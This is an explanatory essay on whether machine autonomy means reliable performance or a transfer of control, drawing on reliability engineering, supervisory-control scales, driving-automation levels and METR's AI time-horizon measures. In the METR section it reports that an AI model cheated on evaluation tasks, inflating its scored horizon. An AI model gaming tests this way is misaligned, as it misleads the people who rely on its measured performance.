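# What autonomy means in safety-critical machines: reliable performance or transfer of control

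## Safety-critical machines and the question about their autonomy

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misbehaviour can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Aircraft flight controls, nuclear reactors, weapons and heart pacemakers are familiar examples. Many such machines now do part of their work without a person, and engineers, regulators and philosophers call them autonomous. Some mean that the machine does its job dependably without help, while others mean that people have handed over a decision to it. Both are often true of the same machine, which makes the difference easy to miss.

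The consequences of failure make a system safety-critical, whatever technology it uses. On that basis, the computer scientist John Knight defined the category broadly in *Safety Critical Systems* (2002). It includes emergency telephone services, because people would die during a long outage, and the software engineers use to calculate whether a bridge will stand. One of Knight's cases is the London ambulance service, which switched the whole city from manual to computer-aided dispatch at once on 26 October 1992. The system worked at first but became almost unusable as demand rose during the day. Ambulances went out late, and Knight saw good reason to think that people died or were injured as a result.

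The label has practical force. According to IEEE's *Safety Critical*, an overview from the international engineering association, it settles which standards apply and what evidence of reliability a developer must produce before deployment. The stress on reliability goes back to chemical plants and oil refineries, where many of the field's methods began. Those plants, as Gresham College in London describes them, were once simple enough for people to run by hand with valves, switches and pumps. Accidents came from a corroded pipe or a stuck valve, so the safety of the whole plant rested on the reliability of single parts. (Reliability and safety are still different things: a system can do harm while every part of it works as specified.)

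Automation is a less contested word than autonomy. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a common definition: a device or system independently does something that a human used to do. It is harder to say where automation ends and autonomy begins. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, describes one frequent way of dividing them. An automated toaster heats every kind of bread for the same time, even if the bread burns, while an autonomous one would sense how brown the bread is and stop accordingly. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, has a stricter test: an autonomous system must put together and choose among different courses of action, and a system bound by rules that permit no deviation is only automated. Neither distinction is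 sharp. Goodrich and colleagues mention a clothes dryer with a moisture sensor, which adapts its heat to the laundry until the user switches it to a fixed setting.

### How engineers measure failure

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. The basic quantity behind it is the failure rate: of the units still working, the fraction that fail per hour (or per year, or per thousand miles). If the rate stays constant, the probability that a unit is still working after time t is

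R(t) = exp(−rate × t)

and the mean time to failure is simply 1 divided by the rate. For equipment that technicians repair and return to service, engineers quote the mean time between failures instead. With a constant failure rate the two means are equal. ReliaSoft, in *Limitations of the exponential distribution for reliability analysis*, traces a good deal of confusion between them to that coincidence.

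For example, *Exponential*, a handbook entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, which gives a mean time to failure of 100 hours. The chance that such a unit runs without failing is exp(−0.1), or about 90%, for 10 hours and exp(−1), or about 37%, for 100 hours. A unit will therefore probably fail before it reaches the average life, because a few long-lived units pull the average up. This is true whatever the failure rate. Reliability Analytics Corporation gets the same 37% for an electronic system with a mean of 700 hours that has to run for 700 hours.

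The formula fits only the middle of a product's life, when the failure rate is roughly constant. Failure rates typically start high while manufacturing defects show up, level off for a long period, and climb again as parts wear out. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* calls this pattern the bathtub curve. For equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, engineers count failures per demand rather than per hour. In Knight's example, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

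According to the NIST handbook, the reliability engineer and the customer together decide what counts as a failure, and this matters a lot for arguments about autonomy. If a machine meets a situation outside its design, stops, and calls a person, an engineer can record that as a failure to do the task or as correct behaviour under the specification. The reliability figure depends on that choice, even though the machine and the person do the same things either way.

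### Supervisors and loops

Supervisory control lies between doing a task by hand and leaving it entirely to a machine. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan defined it strictly as an arrangement in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and keep receiving information from it, while the computer controls the process from moment to moment through its own sensors and actuators. Sometimes the machine works continuously and the supervisor steps in to change its instructions. In other cases, the machine carries out one instruction, reports, and waits for the next.

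The arrangement has two advantages. Because the fast feedback happens inside the machine, a slow communication link delays new instructions but does not make the control unstable. The designer also doesn't need to solve every problem in advance, since the ones the machine cannot handle go to the supervisor, although this leaves the supervisor with the hard cases.

The FAA's design rules require that the user stay in command of automated equipment because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. Better engineering weakens only the second reason. The rules also advise designers to let the user override the automation, except when there is not enough time for the user to decide.

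People usually describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides, acts, and observes the result. The best-known definitions come from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguished three kinds of robotic weapon, and the scheme carries over to other machines:

- With a human **in the loop**, a person must approve an action before it happens. An in-the-loop weapon can select a target and fire only on a human command.
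- With a human **on the loop**, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, the machine acts without any human input or interaction.

The vocabulary is older than that debate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the US Department of Defense should stop using the phrase. One of his reasons, which is hard to refute, is that the label depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead. If the loop includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only the control of speed and distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the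 loop.

The labels also don't indicate how effective the human's role is. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because supervision can be so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* cites a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but thought oversight useless if the operator merely rubber-stamps each engagement. Even "in the loop" covers a range of designs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways they fail, often for reasons outside the human's control, and warns that the law can end up making the human a scapegoat. The three terms are still useful shorthand if whoever uses them specifies which action the human approves or can stop.

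### Two answers

On the first answer, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it reliably reaches its goals across the situations it meets without a person stepping in to rescue or correct it. Its autonomy therefore depends on how often it would need help. Goodrich and colleagues define a similar measure, the share of a robot's possible courses of behaviour that end in success within the time allowed. A simple thermostat whose only job is to keep a room from getting too warm can get a perfect score on this measure.

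The second answer is that autonomy is a transfer of control. A machine is autonomous to the extent that people have given it the authority to decide or act, which depends on what it is permitted to do rather than what it is able to do. The Defense Science Board says that autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorized entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. On this view, the main questions are which decisions the machine makes and who could still stop it.

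Regulators have to deal with both reliable performance and transfer of control. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, report on a workshop in Manchester where six British regulatory and assurance bodies, for fields including nuclear power, rail and aviation, discussed what would persuade them that an inspection robot is safe. The evidence they wanted included reliable operation in harsh environments and guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed, and a developer could supply either without the other.

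### A hypothetical infusion pump

A hypothetical hospital infusion pump, with invented figures, illustrates the separation. The pump delivers a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure. A doctor sets the target pressure. Every five minutes, the pump measures the actual pressure and calculates a new dose, making 288 adjustments a day.

The pump has two settings that the hospital can vary separately. One is its error rate, the share of adjustments in which it works out a wrong dose; the manufacturer lowers it with better sensors and software. The other is whether a nurse must confirm each new dose before the pump delivers it, and the hospital can change that with a line in its rules. Assume that a nurse who checks doses catches nine out of ten wrong ones. Over 10,000 adjustments, about five weeks of continuous use, the number of wrong doses that reach patients would then be:

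| Pump's error rate | Nurse must confirm | Pump acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

On the first answer, the pump becomes more autonomous as you move down the table, and on the second, as you move right. The top right cell holds a pump with full authority over the dose and a poor record. If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, the formula for R(t), with adjustments in place of hours, gives this pump about a 6% chance of getting through a day without a mistake, compared with about 97% for the better pump. The bottom left cell holds a pump that hardly ever needs a nurse but isn't allowed to do anything without one. The hospital can reduce wrong doses by improving the pump or by adding the nurse, but only improving the pump makes the pump itself more reliable.

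The nine-in-ten figure is the weakest part of the example because it assumes that a nurse who has just approved thousands of correct doses checks the next one as carefully as the first.

There are also options between requiring the nurse's confirmation and doing without it. The pump could display each new dose for thirty seconds and then deliver it unless the nurse presses stop, which would put the nurse on the loop. DiNapoli's difficulty also applies here. Even when the pump acts alone, a doctor chose the target pressure, so there is a human in the loop if the loop is defined to include the whole treatment.

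Some writers accept both answers and distinguish self-sufficiency (a machine's capability to do its task without help) from self-directedness (its freedom from outside control while it does the task). Others would drop the word "autonomy". The disagreement covers five points, which the pump can illustrate. The first is whether a manufacturer can show an error rate of 1 in 10,000 before the hospital stops requiring confirmation, or only afterwards, on patients. The second is whether a nurse who has left the dose to the pump for months can take over when it fails. The third is speed, because a patient's blood pressure may fall faster than anyone can read the display and respond. The fourth is the number of confirmations, since forty such pumps on one ward would require eight a minute. The fifth is whether anyone would still have a reason to want a nurse to be able to refuse the dose if the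 pump never made a mistake.

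## Autonomy as reliable performance without human help

A delivery robot's owner might let it cross a city alone, with nobody approving its route or able to stop it remotely. But if the robot gets stuck at a kerb or loses track of where it is every few hundred metres, a member of staff has to go out and free it each time. The owner has handed over every decision about the journey, which is quick to do, but still has to employ one attendant per robot until the engineering improves. Calling this robot autonomous confuses what its owner permits with what it can do without help.

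Ordinary usage gives this view some support. *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design* (Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues, 2018) repeats an example from the engineer Bruce Clough, who held that a bacterium is more autonomous than a toddler. Clough was arguing that autonomy doesn't require intelligence, but the natural explanation of his ranking is that a bacterium survives without help, while a toddler needs someone's care all day.

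The argument is stronger where failures injure people. Declaring an infusion pump independent of the nurses changes who is watching it but does not reduce the need for supervision. If the pump gets one dose in a hundred wrong, the hospital must either keep a nurse nearby or accept the harm.

Few authors say outright that autonomy is reliability. Huang and colleagues come closest with a definition that Goodrich and colleagues quote, in which a robot's autonomy is "its own capability to achieve its mission goals". Even this definition doesn't require reliability, since a robot may be capable of achieving its goals but do so only some of the time. The view is much more common in how engineers measure autonomy. Anyone who ranks machines by how rarely they need help is treating autonomy as reliability, whatever definition they started from.

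### How long an operator can ignore a robot

Researchers in human-robot interaction began with the operator's time. In the early 2000s, Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall at Brigham Young University worked with a quantity called neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably while its operator attends to something else. They set this neglect time against the interaction time, the time the operator then needs to get the robot working properly again. The two give fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can run:

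fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one robot runs unattended, the operator can serve others. The number of others is the robot's neglect time divided by the interaction time, and the 1 counts the robot itself. Suppose a warehouse robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. Its fan-out is 10, and it rises to 19 if better navigation extends the nine minutes to eighteen. A delivery robot that runs for two minutes between ten-minute rescues has a fan-out of 1.2, which in practice means one attendant per robot.

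A better screen that halves the interaction time could also raise the warehouse's fan-out from 10 to 19, but the robots would go wrong as often as before. Fan-out therefore describes the robot and its interface together, and neglect time is the better guide to the robot. The formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting when two need attention at once. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added this waiting time, which lowers the fan-out. Neglect time can be long for reasons other than reliability. A Mars rover, for example, works for hours between instructions partly because of its distance from Earth.

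Goodrich and colleagues later stopped using the operator's time to measure autonomy and used the success measure described earlier, which they call fulfillment. The further a robot falls short of a perfect score, the more help it needs. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a grid of 17 by 17 cells, with a penalty for moving into a wall. When the robot went in its intended direction only 40% of the time, the best policy available kept it near the start, because the narrow gaps on the way made a collision likely. A second robot that went in its intended direction 90% of the time had high fulfillment, but it also had more time and a stronger incentive to pursue a distant goal, so steering alone doesn't account for the difference. Reliability in this sense is very different from safety, because the first robot avoided collisions by staying near the start but scored low for not reaching its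 goal.

### Miles per disengagement

Driving has the best-known measure of this kind. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement each year. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or the test driver has to take over for safety. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a figure that newspapers could use to rank companies. Waymo's figure rose from about 13,000 miles per disengagement in 2019 to about 30,000 in 2020, when it drove less than half as far as the year before.

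Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, call the disengagement rate a bad measure because a company can lower it by choosing favourable routes, times of day or weather. Suppose a car disengages once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in city centres. If it drives half its miles in each, the company reports 1,905 miles per disengagement. If it drives 90% of its miles on motorways, the company reports 6,897 with the same software.

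The figure also depends on the company's judgement, because the company decides which takeovers were necessary for safety and which were merely cautious, and only the necessary ones count. The company can also improve the figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, but this would make the testing more dangerous.

In April 2025, when the annual report was still compulsory, the department proposed replacing it with reports on more specific events, such as failures of the driving system. The rules would then no longer include the measure, but anyone with a log of takeovers could still calculate it.

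A high average distance between disengagements can also make a car seem more reliable than it is. If disengagements come at a constant rate, the formula for R(t) applies with miles in place of hours. A car that averages 1,000 miles between disengagements then has a 50% chance of completing a 693-mile journey without one. For a 99% chance, the journey can be no longer than 10 miles.

Gyagenda and Roth's own measure compares a robot with a requirement instead of counting interventions. They derive it from the way industry describes human jobs. Skill becomes the set of capabilities the task demands, responsibility becomes reliability, and effort becomes speed of response. For each capability, they define

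reliability = required variance / actual variance

as long as the robot meets the requirement, and zero if it doesn't. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and here it measures how widely the robot's errors spread.) Take a car that must hold its position in the lane with a standard deviation of no more than 10 cm. A car that manages 5 cm scores 4, and one at 11 cm scores 0. The sudden drop is deliberate. For Gyagenda and Roth, a capability exists only if its performance is acceptable, which is about as strong a version of the reliability view as anyone has written down.

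However, someone has to choose the requirement. Gyagenda and Roth mention that a lane-keeping task could allow an error of 4% of the lane's width or 20%. If both limits represent the same multiple of the standard deviation, a regulator who switches from 4% to 20% multiplies the car's measured reliability by 25 without changing the car. Their framework also applies only to robots in fully autonomous mode, so the transfer of control happens before measurement begins.

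### METR's time horizon

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with software tools. The most prominent measure for them is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on each task six times, up to a limit on time and output. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p for a task of length t:

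ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

METR's work gives good reasons to treat this as a measure of reliability. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The peer-reviewed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, with better reasoning and tool use also contributing.

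As of August 2026, the model most recently added to METR's chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in May with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 50% figure is a lower bound because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) introduced that set of tasks in January, it already contained few tasks that the newest models could not do, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

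In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented a new round of METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the round includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

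METR warns that a 16-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, and not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people new to the project, so someone who knows the code would often need less time. The tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

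The definition of success can change the result more than any of this. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. An agent that cheats on a test has, in a sense, managed without help, but it hasn't done the intended task, so anyone scoring autonomy has to decide how to count cheating.

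The human completion times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in those times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the chart is better evidence of a decline in the help agents need than of how much help a given agent needs now.

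### A constant chance of failure

A 50% success rate is far too low for almost any safety-critical use. A 99% horizon would be more relevant, but METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. This is the constant failure rate of reliability engineering. Success then falls exponentially with length, and the 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

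p = 0.5^(t / h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

For 80%, this is 0.32 × h, and for 99% it is 0.0145 × h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. For one failure in 10,000, the target that Knight gives for the shutdown software at Sizewell B, the tasks would have to last no more than 8 seconds. (A demand on a reactor's shutdown system isn't much like a programming task, but the comparison gives a sense of the distance.)

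The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) and found that it fitted METR's early data well. He suggested that it fits because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Human success rates in the same data fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts, possibly because people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord left open whether the model would hold for other sets of tasks.

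Measured horizons allow a check. METR produced the figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure rate is constant | Reported 80% horizon | Reported 80% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

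All three ratios are below 0.32, so the agents are less dependable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizons. The gap grows at higher required success rates. For GPT-5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes, while extending the logistic curve through the two reported points gives about 30 seconds. Both numbers are model estimates, not measurements, and the fourfold difference between them is a good reason to distrust both.

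Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found a further departure from a constant failure rate. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for the models. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 30 minutes would complete 95% of 2-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute ones. If the two are about equally difficult, its success rates on them should be similar.

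METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task carried the same risk of failure per minute, six runs would all succeed or all fail on at most about 7% of the tasks, not the two thirds observed. A good part of GPT-5's unreliability therefore came from differences between tasks rather than random slips during them.

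Work inside a company shows a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in October 2026 completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant over the course of a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, while a constant failure rate would have given 5% for the longer tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

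This variation helps the reliability view in one respect. If failures cluster in recognisable kinds of task, an operator can give the agent the kinds it handles well and keep the rest, much as an engineer restricts a machine to its operating envelope. An agent with poor average performance could then be reliable on the tasks it is given. But someone has to tell the two kinds apart beforehand, and six successes in six attempts are far too few to show a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

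On average, agents do worse on real work than on the benchmark. Naam estimates that they reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with hours on METR's chart. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project finishes a task faster than METR's newcomers do, so the same task counts as shorter. Naam estimates that this effect accounts for up to a factor of ten, but he finds that the companies' figures fall short of projections from the benchmark by factors of 33 and 41.

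### Authority without reliability, and reliability without authority

When a nurse must confirm its doses, the better of the two infusion pumps is dependable but makes no dosing decisions itself. If autonomy is reliable performance, this pump is highly autonomous, but many people would find it odd to call a machine autonomous when it needs a nurse's confirmation every five minutes.

A defender of the view can answer that the pump doesn't need the nurse. She changes the dose in about one of every 10,000 confirmations, and in the rest the pump would have given the same dose without her. Similarly, a learner who is ready for the driving test can already drive, even though the instructor still has a brake pedal, because the instructor hasn't touched it for weeks.

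The answer works only if it counts just the help a machine needs, not the help that rules impose, and some of the measures don't separate the two. If each confirmation takes the nurse 15 seconds, the pump's neglect time is five minutes and its fan-out is 21, however good its dosing is. The hospital could raise the fan-out by changing its rules. A disengagement rate is better in this respect, at least in theory, because it leaves out takeovers that safety didn't require.

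Defining autonomy as reliable performance without human help also has a drawback. It makes autonomy a capacity that a machine may never get to use, and one that very simple machines have a great deal of. Goodrich and colleagues accept this for their thermostat, while adding that it can't do many interesting things. The definition is reasonable for thermostats, but a doctor can't learn from it who will decide on the patient's next dose.

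The opposite case is a machine that is undependable and in full control. Beernaert and colleagues build this possibility into their definition, which multiplies a system's independence by a term for the complexity of its task:

autonomy = independence × (1 − exp(−complexity / benchmark))

Independence ranges from 0 to 1, and the benchmark sets the scale for complexity. The formula does not include performance. Beernaert and colleagues point out that one could easily make any system highly autonomous by giving it vast freedom to decide and cutting off all outside interaction, though most systems would then perform badly.

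On the performance view, a machine that is cut off from help may still need it. A pump that gets one adjustment in a hundred wrong makes about three errors a day, and if nobody corrects them, it is better described as abandoned than autonomous. Beernaert and colleagues also rely on performance more than is apparent from their formula, because they assume from the start that every system they evaluate performs satisfactorily. Without that assumption, two pumps that decide alone on equally complex tasks would get the same score even if one were nearly always wrong.

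The reply is fair as a point about the word, but it is much weaker as a guide to danger. A ranking by reliability puts the unsupervised bad pump near the bottom for autonomy, so a hospital that reserved its strictest checks for its most autonomous machines would look at that pump last. The defender can say that the hospital should compare each machine's authority with its reliability, and worry when a machine has more authority than its reliability justifies. That is good advice, but it requires the hospital to track authority, which a definition of autonomy as reliability leaves out.

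## Autonomy as transfer of control from people to machines

People who define machine autonomy as a transfer of control treat the quality of the machine's decisions as a separate question. They use the word "autonomy" much as people use it for provinces. If a national parliament gives a province power over its schools, the province gains autonomy on the day the law takes effect, and it doesn't lose any if exam results get worse.

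The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, starts from political and medical uses of the word and argues that, for machines, self-governance is a matter of control. One of his examples is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Wheeler describes two kinds of autonomy. The demanding kind requires a machine to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. A machine has the milder kind when people cede a significant degree of control to it within its domain, as they do with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Wheeler denies that a car is autonomous "in any reasonable sense of the term" to the extent that it must check with a person before it classifies an object or acts. He would presumably say the same of an infusion pump that needs a nurse to confirm every dose, even if it gets only one dose in 10,000 wrong.

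Under the Defense Science Board's definition, the delegated authority has specific boundaries. If a commander let an unmanned aircraft choose its route but not its target, the aircraft would have autonomy only over the route. The Board found in 2016 that people still operated the vast majority of the US military's robots and unmanned vehicles by remote control. A remotely controlled aircraft has nobody on board, but a pilot on the ground makes the decisions, so the aircraft has little autonomy however well it flies.

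The Board discusses reliability mainly under the heading of trust. It wants people to be able to tell whether a system in use is operating reliably and within its competence, and to act if it isn't. It is sensible to treat reliability separately from autonomy. If "autonomous" already meant "reliable", an unreliable autonomous system would be a contradiction in terms, yet worry about such systems led the Board to put trust at the centre of its recommendations.

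### Sheridan's ten levels

Control can pass to a machine by degrees. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of these degrees in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and many later scales are based on theirs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the best-known wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases that wording and adds what the infusion pump would do at each level.

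| Level | What the computer does | The infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The nurse works out and sets every dose |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The pump lists every permitted dose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The pump shows three suitable doses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The pump recommends a dose, which the nurse sets by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The pump delivers the dose once the nurse confirms |
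| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | The pump displays the dose for thirty seconds, then delivers it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump delivers the dose and reports it to the nurses' station |
| 8 | Acts and informs the person only if asked | The pump keeps a log that a nurse can open |
| 9 | Acts and informs the person only if it decides to | The pump reports only the doses it classes as unusual |
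| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The pump delivers doses with no log, alarm or stop button |

The nurse is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the nurse learns after the pump has acted, so the scale ranks both who decides and who finds out. It doesn't rank how good the doses are. The hospital could move a pump that gets one dose in a hundred wrong to level 10 in an afternoon.

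A single number is too crude for most machines, since people may hand over one part of a task and keep another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages and allowed each stage its own level:

1. acquiring information (the pump measures blood pressure)
2. analysing it (the pump works out whether the pressure is really falling or the patient has just moved an arm)
3. selecting a decision or action (the pump chooses a dose)
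4. implementing the action (the pump's motor delivers the dose)

The pump that waits for confirmation is highly automated at every stage except the third. A bedside monitor that measures and interprets blood pressure but leaves the dose to the nurse is highly automated at the first two stages and hardly at all at the others. A single overall level for each device would not show that they differ both in who picks the dose and in who runs the motor.

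Reliability matters when a designer chooses a level for each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues would have the designer first ask how a proposed level would affect the workload, situation awareness and skills of the people involved, and their tendency to become complacent. The automation's reliability is a secondary criterion, as are the risks of its decisions and actions. A hospital can use a pump's reliability to decide whether to move it from level 5 to level 7. This makes sense only if a pump at level 7 could be reliable or unreliable, so reliability cannot be part of what the level means.

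### Who drives, who watches and who is the fallback

Driving has the most influential scale of this type. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, sorts driving features by the roles of the person and the system in what it calls the dynamic driving task. This task includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events, but not choosing a destination. The fallback is the person or system that must take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a safe state when normal operation fails.

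| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

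A person using a Level 2 feature must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the person may stop supervising but must respond when the system asks for help, which is demanding if the request comes suddenly. At Level 4 nobody needs to respond. Features up to Level 3 must disengage immediately when the user asks, while those at Levels 4 and 5 may delay, for example until the car is out of a tight curve. Some vehicles have no driving controls, so a passenger can intervene only by demanding a stop, for example with an emergency lever.

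The manufacturer assigns a feature's level of driving automation based on what it designed the feature to do. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could conclusively establish that level. A Level 5 feature doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person designated to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 even though a test driver has to supervise it and sometimes take over. The number of miles per disengagement could therefore fall by half without the level changing.

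SAE International adds that a higher level isn't necessarily better or more advanced. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology, but it is classified at a lower level because it relies on a person as its fallback.

J3016 does not fit the transfer view perfectly, however. Its definition of an automated driving system requires hardware and software that are "collectively capable" of the whole driving task, so a manufacturer can't turn ordinary cruise control into Level 5 just by removing the driver. The manufacturer normally assigns a level based on what it knows from development and testing, so performance indirectly affects the level.

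Legal limits are a bigger difficulty for the view that autonomy is simply authority. Under SAE International's levels, a car that can drive on every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if Canadian law keeps it out of Canada, because the restriction doesn't come from its technology. If autonomy were simply authority, the law would have reduced this car's autonomy. SAE International explains that the roles it defines are technical rather than legal. Its levels therefore describe how the designer divides the work between person and system, which usually matches what the law permits but doesn't have to.

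SAE International also advises against the word "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI have long used it for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently", a definition that combines ability and authority, which the rival views separate. In casual use, the word then came to mean much the same as "automated". Some people now apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some US state laws apply it from about Level 3 up. The word also obscures whether a car relies on communication with outside systems, in which case SAE International would call it cooperative. In law, autonomy means self-government, which even the most advanced driving system lacks because it runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands.

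### Operators, approvers and observers

AI agents also raise this issue, with the added complication that the same model can run under very different supervision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately rather than let it rise with capability. They start from a common definition in robotics, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time", but define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Replacing "ability" with "design" makes autonomy a matter of transferring control rather than performing reliably.

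Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user only has to authorize actions in specified risky situations.
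5. As an observer, the user can monitor the agent but has no other role.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that has the same model and tools at each level and is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user plans the research and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, perhaps doing the data analysis themselves and leaving the reading to the agent. At Level 3, the agent does the research over a longer period and asks which topics to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. The example shows that developers can vary supervision without changing the agent. Feng and colleagues only sketch it, though, and don't establish how good the finished report would be at each level.

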